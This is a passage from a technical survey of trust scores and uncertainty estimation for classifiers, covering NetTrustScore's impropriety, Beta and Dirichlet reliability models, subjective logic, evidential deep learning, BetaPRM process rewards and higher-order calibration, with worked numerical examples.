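For $\beta$ above 1, this curve bends upwards, so its highest point is at one of the ends. The values there are the same as before, $p$ at $c = 1$ and $1-p$ at $c = 0$, so complete certainty is still the best report whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong.

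A higher $\beta$ can even make exaggeration more rewarding. A wrong answer with confidence 1 has a trust of 0 for any $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ lowers the trust only of wrong answers with confidence below 1. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the trust of a wrong answer at 0.6 from 0.40 to 0.16, but that of a wrong answer at 0.9 only from 0.10 to 0.01. The mean trust of the ten answers falls from 0.63 to 0.573, while claiming certainty on all ten still scores 0.70. The gain from exaggerating therefore grows from 0.07 to 0.127.

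No other choice of positive exponents makes the score proper. In a proper score, the expected trust must be highest at $c = p$ for every belief $p$. The slope of

$$pc^{\alpha} + (1-p)(1-c)^{\beta}$$

must then be zero at $c = p$, which requires

$$\alpha p^{\alpha} = \beta (1-p)^{\beta}$$

As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the left side rises from 0 to $\alpha$ and the right side falls from $\beta$ to 0. They are equal at exactly one value of $p$, so honest reporting can be the best policy only at that value.

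Small, equal exponents come close, however. If both exponents equal some number $a$ below 1, the best report satisfies

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

For a true chance of 0.8, the best report is 0.94 when $a$ is 0.5 and 0.82 when $a$ is 0.1. At $a = 0$ every answer would have a trust of 1, so to see what happens as $a$ approaches zero, one has to rescale the score by subtracting 1 and dividing by $a$. This doesn't change which report is best. For a right answer,

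$$\frac{c^{a}-1}{a} \to \ln c \quad \text{as } a \to 0$$

and for a wrong answer the limit is $\ln(1-c)$. These are the two parts of the log score, which is proper.

The two premises are compatible with honest reporting, since the Brier penalty also falls as confidence in a right answer rises and grows with confidence in a wrong one. A developer could therefore define trust as one minus the squared difference between confidence and outcome, and plot its density in the same way. The ten answers would then have a mean trust of 0.795, which would rise to 0.800 after recalibration and fall to 0.70 if the model's confidence were 1 for every answer.

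### Criticism from simulations, and a defence

Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, tested NetTrustScore on 400 simulated datasets of 15,000 cases each. One of their classifiers returned the true probability of each outcome. Another put the cases in the same order but gave the wrong probabilities. NetTrustScore ranked the classifier with the wrong probabilities higher. Vashistha and Farahi point out that this could mislead someone into thinking the true probabilities were not the best possible.

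This can happen because of the formula for expected trust. A classifier that keeps the cases in the same order but moves its probabilities away from 0.5 gets a higher expected trust than one that reports the true probabilities.

Vashistha and Farahi call a model trustworthy if it allows the best possible decisions across a range of tasks. By that standard the two classifiers are equal, because a user can make the same decisions with either one by choosing a suitable cut-off. They conclude that ranking matters and calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient. This assumes that the user can find the right cut-off. A doctor who takes a reported 0.9 at face value would be better off with the true probabilities.

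Trust densities can be defended as descriptions, which don't need a proper score (one that rewards accurate confidence). An ordinary classifier isn't trained to maximise its trust score, and a developer who uses a density to find confident mistakes on hammers isn't rewarding the network. A cluster near zero is worth investigating whether or not the score is proper. This defence fails when people use mean trust to choose between models, decide when to stop training or certify a product, because the selection then favours exaggerated confidence, even if nobody intends it.

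### Known answers and unclear groups

Calculating question-answer trust requires the right answer to each question, which Wong and colleagues assume comes from an all-knowing "oracle". They hoped that developers would compute the scores regularly to notice when a model in use stops being trustworthy, but this is possible only if someone keeps marking the model's new answers as right or wrong.

Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran into this limit in *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models*. They wanted to find suspicious answers on unlabelled images of digits and clothing, some of which were corrupted, so they used the Trust Score of Jiang and colleagues, which compares distances to training examples and needs no new labels. Their system flagged answers with a confidence between 0.65 and 0.95 and a Trust Score below 1, and a person labelled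 15 of them in each round. They used NetTrustScore only to evaluate the retrained network on images with known labels.

After 20 rounds, this network had higher accuracy and a higher NetTrustScore than one retrained on randomly chosen images. However, the system also added distorted copies of the images it selected, while the random method did not, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from selecting images by trust.

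The papers that introduced trust densities are also unclear about which questions belong in each density. Wong and colleagues describe the density for $z$ as covering all questions "answered as" $z$, which suggests grouping by the model's answer, but they use $z$ for the true answer. Hryniowski and colleagues define the groups by the model's answer but plot the "monitor" density by the true answer.

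Grouping by the true answer can give very different results from grouping by the model's answer. Suppose a network is given 100 photographs of monitors and 100 of screens, and labels them all "monitor" with confidence 0.6. Grouped by true answer, monitors have a mean trust of 0.6 and screens 0.4. Grouped by the model's answer, "monitor" has a mean trust of 0.5, and "screen" has no density because the network never gave that answer. The first grouping shows how the network handles each kind of object, which someone collecting training data would want to know. A user sees only the network's answer, so the second grouping is more relevant to deciding whether to rely on it.

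### Trust scores in finance

In *Insights into Fairness through Trust*, Wong, Hryniowski and Wang (2020) applied the scores to a network that predicts whether credit card customers will default. They used 30,000 customer records from Taiwan. The network had an accuracy of 0.709 and a NetTrustScore of 0.618, with a mean trust of 0.734 for right answers and 0.335 for wrong ones. They took this difference in mean trust as a sign that the network was quite overconfident.

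The numbers don't support that reading. A mean trust of 0.335 for wrong answers means that their average confidence was 0.665. The average over all answers was therefore

$$0.709 \times 0.734 + 0.291 \times 0.665 = 0.714$$

which is almost exactly the accuracy. The network could still have been overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others, but it was not overconfident on average.

With only two classes, the top probability is always at least 0.5, so right answers have a trust of at least 0.5 and wrong answers at most 0.5. Higher trust for right answers is therefore guaranteed. A calibrated two-class model also normally has a NetTrustScore below its accuracy. The model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, for example, has an accuracy of 0.70 but a mean trust of 0.58.

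The same study introduced demographic trust spectra, which give the mean trust for groups of customers. Mean trust was similar for men and women. It was about 2 percentage points lower for customers with a high school education than for those with graduate degrees, and 3.6 points lower for customers aged 50 or over than for those in their twenties. Wong and colleagues suggest that such gaps may indicate bias and deserve investigation.

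A gap in mean trust can come from lower accuracy or different confidence, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Equal scores are not evidence of fairness either. If a model wrongly predicted default for some men and wrongly predicted repayment for the same share of women, with equal confidence, the two groups could have the same mean trust, although only the men would lose access to credit. The trust matrix is more informative here because it shows that the network was more confident when it wrongly predicted default than when it wrongly predicted repayment, which matters to people a bank might refuse.

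### Trust scores in medicine

Medical studies have mostly used NetTrustScore to compare models. Lee and colleagues tested networks on ultrasound images of burns on dead pigs, where the task was to separate one depth of burn from all others. Their own network, BurnNet, had the highest accuracy (0.99) and the highest NetTrustScore (0.90). DenseNet121 had a higher NetTrustScore than VGG16 (0.79 against 0.76) but slightly lower accuracy (0.88 against 0.89). Lee and colleagues attribute BurnNet's higher score to the greater margin by which it separates the classes. A greater margin also raises the score when the network is overconfident, so calibration results would have been needed to show whether BurnNet's margin was justified.

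*Video-based formative and summative assessment of surgical tasks using deep learning* (Yanik, Kruger and colleagues, 2023) made better use of separate scores for right and wrong answers. The network watches videos of trainees cutting a circle out of gauze and predicts whether they pass. On the main dataset, mean trust was above 0.9 for right answers and around 0.3 for wrong ones, which implies that the network's average confidence when wrong was about 0.7. Yanik and colleagues inferred that the network needed more data. On a new group of 12 trainees, accuracy fell from 0.955 to 0.876. NetTrustScore also fell, from 0.926 to 0.844 for passes and from 0.868 to 0.831 for fails.

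Some studies treat certainty as a sign of reliability. *Deep Learning for Video-Based Assessment of Endotracheal Intubation Skills* (2024), on judging how well clinicians insert breathing tubes, considers a two-class model more reliable the farther its probabilities are from 0.5. *Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze* (2025), on a similar task, counts a model as trustworthy only if its NetTrustScores are above 0.8. In that study, adding gaze data raised the score for successful attempts from 0.741 to 0.906 and slightly lowered the score for unsuccessful ones, from 0.943 to 0.935.

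A fixed threshold of this kind can reject a calibrated model and accept an overconfident one. Suppose every answer in a two-class task has an 85% chance of being right. A model that reports a confidence of 0.85 each time is perfectly calibrated, but its expected trust is 0.745, so it fails. If the same model reported a confidence of 1 each time, its expected trust would be 0.85 and it would pass.

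In *Towards Building a Trustworthy Deep Learning Framework for Medical Image Analysis*, Ma, He and colleagues (2023) averaged question-answer trust only over test images from patients who had the disease. This draws attention to missed cases, which can be the most dangerous errors, but it ignores false alarms. A model that diagnosed the disease in every patient, healthy or sick, with complete confidence would get a perfect trust score of 1.

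## Representing uncertainty about reliability with Beta and Dirichlet distributions

A model's reliability is its chance of being right on a new question of the same kind as those it was tested on. A small test set leaves this chance uncertain, and a second-order distribution over the chance shows how uncertain it is. A trust density instead shows how the model's scores vary from question to question. When the evidence is a count of right and wrong answers, the usual second-order distribution is the Beta distribution, and the Dirichlet distribution extends it to several classes. Some networks output such a distribution for a single input, where there are no past answers to count.

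### Learning from a track record

Let $p$ be a model's reliability, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before anyone has seen an answer. This starting assumption is a uniform prior. If the answers are independent, the chance of a particular record with $r$ right and $s$ wrong is $p^r(1-p)^s$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this chance and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. This gives a Beta distribution:

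$$f(p) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\,\Gamma(\beta)}\,p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}, \qquad \alpha = r+1, \quad \beta = s+1$$

The factor in front only rescales the density. For a whole number $n$, $\Gamma(n)$ is $(n-1)!$. Another right answer multiplies the density by $p$, which adds 1 to $\alpha$, and another wrong answer adds 1 to $\beta$. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

The table compares a short record, a long one and the earlier ten-answer example.

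| Right | Wrong | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that reliability is below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.121 | 30% |
| 799 | 199 | Beta(800, 200) | 0.80 | 0.013 | under 0.01% |
| 7 | 3 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.131 | 71% |

The 30% comes from integrating the density of Beta(8, 2), $72p^7(1-p)$, from 0 to 0.75, which gives $9(0.75)^8 - 8(0.75)^9 = 0.30$. Someone who needs a reliability of at least 0.75 therefore has much better reason to use the model with the long record, although the two distributions have the same mean.

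The mean for the short record is 0.8 rather than 7/8 because a uniform prior has the same effect as adding one right and one wrong answer to the record. With 998 real answers, those two added answers barely change the mean.

The calculation treats every answer as independent evidence. If someone tests a model on eight rewordings of one question, the distribution becomes as narrow as it would after eight unrelated questions, even if the model would get either all the rewordings right or all of them wrong.

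### Reputation systems and forgetting

Buyers in online markets such as eBay had a similar problem, because they had to judge sellers they had never met. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed treating positive feedback as $r$ and negative feedback as $s$. A half-satisfied customer can add 0.5 to each, and an expensive purchase can count for more than a cheap one. The site then rescales the mean to run from −1 to 1, so a newcomer starts at 0 and a seller with 7 good reports and 1 bad one has a rating of 0.6.

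A long record is still a poor guide if the next case differs from the earlier ones. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. A model's record of a thousand right answers to easy questions can be just as misleading about how it will handle a hard one.

Sellers also change over time, and so do models when developers update them. Jøsang and Ismail therefore give old feedback less weight. Before adding each new result, their method multiplies both totals by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

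$$r_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,r_{\text{old}} + y, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,s_{\text{old}} + (1-y)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The two totals are enough, so there is no need to store the full history.

Suppose a model gives 25 right answers and then, after a faulty update, 25 wrong ones. With $\lambda = 1$, which weights all answers equally, the estimated reliability is 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.9$ it is 0.14, much closer to the truth. But with $\lambda = 0.9$ the total weight of the evidence can never exceed $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 10 answers, so the distribution stays wide even if the model never changes. A model that had always been right would have an estimated reliability of at most 11/12.

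### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, which Jøsang also developed, expresses a Beta distribution as an opinion. An opinion about a statement such as "this model's next answer will be right" consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$, uncertainty $u$ and a base rate $a$. The first three add up to 1:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Seven right answers and one wrong one give (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), while the long record gives (0.799, 0.199, 0.002). The third number is the uncertainty, which depends only on the number of answers and is 1 when there are none.

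The base rate is the probability one would assign without any evidence. The projected probability divides up the uncertainty accordingly:

$$P = b + a\,u$$

With a base rate of 0.5, the short record has a projected probability of 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, the mean of Beta(8, 2). If similar models are usually right 90% of the time, a base rate of 0.9 is more suitable and raises the projected probability to 0.88. The same change in base rate would change the long record's projected probability of 0.8 by less than 0.001.

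Opinions are useful when the evidence comes through other people. Suppose a tester reports the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) about a model, and a buyer's opinion of the tester's advice is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Discounting multiplies the tester's belief and disbelief by the buyer's belief in the tester, and everything else becomes uncertainty:

$$b' = 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56, \qquad d' = 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08, \qquad u' = 0.36$$

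Doubt about the tester weakens the evidence but does not count against the model, since a bad tester may have praised a good model. When converted back into counts, the eight answers are now equivalent to about 3.6.

This rule discounts long records heavily. If the same tester reported the 998 answers, the discounted uncertainty would be 0.2016, equivalent to about eight answers. At this level of trust in the tester, no record, however long, can count for more than about eight answers.

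The right way to combine two reports depends on whether they share evidence. If two testers each saw 7 right and 1 wrong on different questions, one adds the counts, and 14 right and 2 wrong give (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). If both watched the same eight answers, adding would count the evidence twice. Averaging fusion, the rule for that case, weights each opinion by the other's uncertainty:

$$b = \frac{b_1 u_2 + b_2 u_1}{u_1+u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{2u_1u_2}{u_1+u_2}$$

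Two identical opinions of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) then remain (0.7, 0.1, 0.2).

### Opinions inside a neural network

*There Is Hope After All* (Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan, 2020) introduced DeepTrust, an early attempt to apply this logic to the parts of a neural network. DeepTrust attaches opinions to the training examples, their labels and the network's weights. When the network multiplies an input by a weight, DeepTrust combines their opinions into an opinion about whether both are sound. When the network adds the products, DeepTrust combines their opinions by averaging fusion. During training, an output close enough to its label counts as positive evidence, and any other output as negative. The final score is the projected probability of the whole network's opinion.

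The method requires opinions about the data as input, and Cheng and colleagues assume that whoever collected the data will supply them. In their main experiment, they altered some of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and assigned total uncertainty to the altered examples. They compared a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to a network with two hidden layers of 500 units each.

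| Labels altered | Accuracy, one layer | Accuracy, two layers | Trust, one layer | Trust, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 67.9% | 65.2% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 36.1% | 37.2% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the trust score can help a developer choose between designs of similar accuracy. But the score does not estimate reliability, because it stays the same between 30% and 100% damage while the one-layer network's accuracy falls by almost half.

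DeepTrust was also applied to a network trained on more than 7,000 state polls from the 2016 US presidential election. The network predicted a win for Hillary Clinton, and DeepTrust gave that prediction a trust of only 0.21. This low score could not have served as a warning before the vote, because the calculation used the actual election results to evaluate the network.

DeepTrust did not cover convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2022) later covered them in *Trustworthiness Evaluation and Trust-Aware Design of CNN Architectures*. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) object in *PaTAS* that DeepTrust mixes fusion, which is meant for several sources' opinions about one statement, with multiplication, which joins opinions about different statements. PaTAS instead uses the opinion about a weight to discount the opinion about the input that passes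 through it. It estimates trust in each weight from the corrections made during training, counting small corrections as evidence for the weight and large ones as evidence against it.

To test this, Ouattara and colleagues put a small patch on a third of the MNIST training images and swapped the labels of the patched 6s and 9s. The trained network classified 98.0% of clean 3s and 97.6% of clean 6s correctly, but PaTAS gave a belief of 0.88 for the 3s and 0.50 for the 6s. PaTAS revealed a problem that accuracy on clean images did not. This gap in belief arises partly because the researchers themselves had marked the patches and swapped labels as untrustworthy. The belief was also 0.50 for patched 6s, only 1% of which the network classified correctly. Ouattara and colleagues say that their score is not a probability of being correct.

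In another test, the researchers altered labels without specifying in PaTAS's input which ones were wrong. Trust fell from 0.998 to 0.682 when 10% of the labels were wrong, and it was still 0.681 when half were. PaTAS detected that some labels were wrong, but not how many. Trust varied with the share of wrong labels only when the researchers supplied the true share.

### Evidence for a single input

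A track record describes a model's answers in general, but a user often wants to know about its answer for one photograph. Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trains a network to output an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. The network is ordinary except that a function with non-negative outputs, such as ReLU, replaces the final softmax.

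The evidence sets the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$:

$$f(p_1,\dots,p_K) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k-1}, \qquad \alpha_k = e_k + 1$$

With two classes, this is the Beta distribution. The belief in each class, the uncertainty and the average class probabilities follow from the total $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$:

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

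Suppose the animal classifier outputs evidence of 8 for fox, 1 for dog and 0 for cat. The parameters are 9, 2 and 1, which total 12, so the uncertainty is 3/12 = 0.25. The average probabilities are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. If the parameters were 90, 20 and 10, the averages would be the same but the uncertainty would be 0.025.

Softmax output cannot represent this difference. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with evenly balanced predictions. Dirichlet parameters of 10, 10 and 10 give each class a probability of 1/3 with an uncertainty of 0.1, which suits a photograph with strong but conflicting features. Parameters of 1, 1 and 1 also give each class a probability of 1/3, but the uncertainty is 1 because there is no evidence for any class.

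A network with many classes has to output far more evidence to express the same confidence as one with few classes, because each class starts with a parameter of 1. With 1,000 classes, for example, evidence of 8 for one class and 1 for another would leave an uncertainty of 0.99 and a top probability below 0.01.

For training, Sensoy and colleagues use the squared error between the true label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. If $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss for one example is

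$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(y_k-\hat{p}_k)^2 + \frac{1-\sum_{k}\hat{p}_k^2}{S+1} + \lambda_t\,\text{KL}\bigl[\text{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha})\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr]$$

The first term is the squared error of the average probabilities, and the second is the variance of the distribution, summed over the classes. The last term penalises evidence for wrong classes. In $\tilde{\alpha}$, the correct class's parameter is reset to 1, and the KL divergence measures how far the resulting distribution is from the one with no evidence. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network does not learn too early to output no evidence for difficult examples.

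If the photograph shows a fox, the first two terms add up to 0.13 and the KL term, at full weight, is 0.27, all from the one unit of evidence for dog. If it shows a dog, the first two terms add up to 1.29 and the KL term is 2.12. Training on mistakes of this kind reduces the evidence for fox. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these produced excessive belief and less stable results.

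On MNIST, the evidential network was 99.3% accurate, about the same as an ordinary network. On photographs from five of the CIFAR-10 classes, it was 83% accurate, compared with 76% for the ordinary network and 84% for dropout. When Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of the digit 1, the ordinary network classified it with high confidence as a 2 and later as a 5, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

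They also tested the digit-trained networks on letters, and the evidential network's class probabilities were closest to an even split. A network that was unsure about everything would have done equally well on this test. That explanation is unlikely, though, because in a separate test on digits, accuracy rose towards 100% as the researchers discarded the more uncertain answers.

When evidence comes from a track record, eight units of it mean that somebody checked eight answers. An evidential network instead learns to output the amount of evidence, and critics dispute whether that output measures the network's epistemic uncertainty.

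### Distributions from ensembles and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Each random draw of the weights produces one set of class probabilities for a photograph, and many draws produce a sample from a second-order distribution. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation. A deep ensemble provides a similar sample, with one set of class probabilities per network. An evidential network needs only one pass, as Gao and colleagues note, so it avoids the extra computation.

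Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, turn an ensemble's cloud into a Dirichlet distribution by matching its means and variances. With two classes, if the networks' probabilities for fox have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the total of the two parameters is

$$S = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1$$

Three networks that give fox probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.0067, so $S$ is 30.5. The earlier three networks, which gave 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, have the same mean but a variance of 0.08, so $S$ is only 1.6, less than the total of 2 for a uniform distribution.

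If all three networks output 0.7, the variance is zero and $S$ is infinite, as if someone had checked infinitely many photographs. Networks can make the same mistake, so their agreement is not equivalent to counted evidence. A variance estimated from three networks is also very imprecise.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki developed their method because evidential training is sensitive to the choice of loss, penalty and output function. In one of their examples, a network without a suitable schedule for the KL penalty raised its evidence for every class equally until its accuracy fell to chance. They report that the ensemble-based distributions were more stable and worked better for deciding which answers to withhold.

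### Reward models that output a distribution

Language models often solve mathematics problems in written steps, and a process reward model scores each step. The score estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right final answer, given the steps so far. To create training data, researchers have a language model complete the solution several times from the same point and count how often it succeeds. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, a standard reward model is trained to predict 0.75, although another 16 attempts could easily have produced 10 or 14 successes.

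Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model called BetaPRM to output a Beta distribution for each step. It predicts a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which give $\alpha = \mu\kappa$ and $\beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$. The training maximises the probability of the observed count of $K$ successes in $N$ attempts:

$$P(K) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\;N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad B(x,y) = \frac{\Gamma(x)\,\Gamma(y)}{\Gamma(x+y)}$$

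The two track records from the start of this section show why this can teach a model when to express uncertainty. For 12 successes out of 16, the narrow Beta(800, 200) gives a probability of 0.20 and the wide Beta(8, 2) gives 0.12. For 6 successes out of 16, the narrow one gives 0.0002 and the wide one gives 0.009. A narrow distribution therefore gives the observed results a higher probability only for the kinds of steps whose success rates the model can predict well.

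Li and colleagues add a penalty equal to a constant times $|\mu - K/N|\,\kappa$, which lowers the concentration $\kappa$ when the mean misses the observed share. Removing the penalty cut accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average. But even a perfect mean rarely equals the share observed in 16 attempts, so the penalty also lowers $\kappa$ for good predictions. The concentration is therefore useful as a signal but can't be read as a literal count of evidence.

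The researchers tested BetaPRM by having it choose among 16 candidate solutions to each problem in four sets of mathematics problems with images. It lowered the scores of candidates with many uncertain steps. It raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over a standard reward model, depending on which of four language models they had trained as the reward model. The two kinds of reward model were about equally good at finding individual wrong steps.

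The width of the distribution can also determine where to use computing time. In a second experiment, the system generated a few candidates and gave each a score with a lower and an upper bound. The bounds were farther apart when the candidate's steps had wide distributions. If the best candidate's lower bound was above every rival's upper bound, the system stopped. Otherwise, it took the rival with the highest upper bound and cut its solution at the earliest step that looked weak, or at the most uncertain step if none did. It then sampled new continuations from there. It could generate up to 16 candidates in all.

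Compared with always generating 16, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2 percentage points. On MathVerse, the largest problem set, one version reached 45.6% accuracy with 11.9 million tokens, while always generating 16 reached 44.5% with 17.9 million.

Li and colleagues also ran the procedure with a standard reward model, substituting $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ for the learned width. BetaPRM was more accurate in all eight comparisons and used fewer tokens in seven. But the two reward models also differ in their means, so some of the advantage may come from better scores rather than from the learned width. Running BetaPRM with its own means and the substitute width would separate the two effects.

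## Whether the spread of a second-order distribution can be believed

BetaPRM's learned widths helped to choose among solutions, but a width can be useful without measuring what the model does not know. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from X-rays whether a bone will need a cast. Suppose it assigns a probability of 50% to a large group of scans. Every scan might be ambiguous, with each patient having an even chance of needing a cast. Or half the scans might clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly not, but the model cannot tell them apart. A better model would help in the second case but not in the first.

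### Dividing uncertainty into two parts

A second-order distribution can represent this difference. It should put all its weight on a probability of 0.5 for the ambiguous scans, and half its weight on 0 and half on 1 for the clear-cut scans. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so only the spread differs.

To turn the spread into a number, researchers commonly use the entropy split that Hofman and colleagues applied to ensembles. If $p$ is a probability drawn from the second-order distribution and $\bar{p}$ is the average of all such draws, then

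$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The base-2 logarithm gives entropy in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The table gives the formula's results for the two groups of scans and for an intermediate group, in which half the scans have a 0.9 chance of needing a cast and half have a 0.1 chance.

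| True chances in the group | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Two independent labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every scan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 for half, 0.1 for half | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 18% |
| 1 for half, 0 for half | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

These figures come from the true probabilities, which nobody can observe. A model calculates the same quantities from its own predicted distribution, and the formula gives an answer even if that distribution is wrong.

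### Why one label per scan is not enough

Ordinary calibration cannot show whether the spread is right. If each scan has one label, such as one doctor's decision, half the labels are positive in all three groups, and more scans would only confirm the 50%.

A second, independent label for each scan solves the problem. Two doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear-cut ones. Ten scans are usually enough to tell the two groups apart, because the chance that the doctors agree on all ten ambiguous scans is only 1 in 1,024.

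The rate of disagreement also measures aleatoric uncertainty directly. For a scan with chance $p$, two independent labels differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Doubling the rate gives the average of $4p(1-p)$, which can stand in for entropy because both are 0 at certainty and 1 at $p = 0.5$. Estimating entropy itself takes more than two labels per scan, because groups with the same disagreement rate can have different average entropies. For example, if 36% of scans were fully ambiguous and the rest were clear positives and clear negatives in equal numbers, pairs of labels would differ 18% of the time, as in the intermediate group, but the average entropy would be 0.36 bits, compared with 0.47 in that group.

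The labels have to be independent. If two doctors discuss a scan before answering, or have learned the same mistaken rule, they will agree too often, and an ambiguous scan will look clear-cut.

Some outcomes also happen only once. Nobody can repeat an operation on the same patient to see how often it would succeed, and Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work for health outcomes of this kind. Asking several doctors to predict the outcome would measure how much the doctors disagree, not the patient's chance of recovery. Repeated labels are easier to get from paid online workers, or from a large model that a small one is learning to imitate, because the large model can answer the same question many times.

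### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if every second-order distribution it predicts matches the distribution of true chances among the inputs that receive that prediction. If the model puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1 for some group of scans, half of those scans must have a true chance of 0 and the other half a true chance of 1.

The model's aleatoric figure then provably equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty in the group, and its epistemic figure equals the average divergence between the true chances for individual inputs and the group's overall chance. The proof makes no assumptions about the data. But the guarantee covers only the group's average, so a single scan may be much more ambiguous than that average.

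True chances can't be observed, so the practical version uses $k$ labels per input. A model is $k$th-order calibrated if it predicts the right distribution of label counts. With two labels per scan, for example, it must predict how often none, one or both are positive. This is ordinary calibration when $k = 1$ and approaches higher-order calibration as $k$ grows, with the remaining error shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. For two classes and 100 labels per input, the probabilities of a perfectly $k$th-order calibrated model are off by at most 0.05 on average.

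A developer can add this kind of calibration to an existing classifier by grouping inputs according to the classifier's prediction and collecting $k$ labels for each input in a sample from every group. The distribution of label shares in each sample becomes the second-order distribution for the whole group. Two classes allow only $k+1$ possible label counts, but ten classes allow 55 with two labels per input and 92,378 with ten. The number of examples the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible counts.

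Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which provides at least 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a network on ordinary single labels, sorted the photographs into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence, and used half the photographs for calibration. On the other half, they compared the predicted aleatoric uncertainty with the average entropy of the human labels in each group. The error shrank as they used more labels per photograph, and using more than two clearly helped.

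The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight close-up. People recognised them easily, so a better network could probably learn to do the same. The photographs with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mainly low-quality or ambiguous, although people disagreed about a few, such as one of a cat in someone's arms, for no obvious reason.

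The experiment treats disagreement among people as randomness in the task, so aleatoric uncertainty here is about which label a person will choose, not about what the photograph shows. A blurred photograph of a cat still has a right answer, which a sharper photograph would reveal.

### The case against evidential learning

Evidential networks usually train on one label per input, and no label tells them how much evidence to report. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2022 that this kind of training cannot produce a meaningful spread. Two later papers developed the argument: Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, and Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*

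Most evidential classifiers are trained with a loss that averages an ordinary penalty over the second-order distribution. For a convex penalty such as squared error, this average is never lower than the penalty at the distribution's mean, so spread can only add to the loss. In the loss of Sensoy and colleagues, the added amount is the variance term, which is 0.031 for Dirichlet parameters of 9, 2 and 1, and 0.003 for parameters of 90, 20 and 10. Both sets of parameters give the same average class probabilities, so the larger set has the lower loss whichever class is correct.

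Without a further penalty, training therefore pushes the distribution towards a single point. Jürgens and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible network, a distribution with no spread minimises the loss. In their experiment, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A distribution with no spread cannot be right for a network with a limited training set, because some uncertainty remains. Other evidential methods average the probabilities first and then compute the loss. For a Dirichlet distribution, the loss then does not depend on the spread, and repeated training on the same data produced widely varying parameters.

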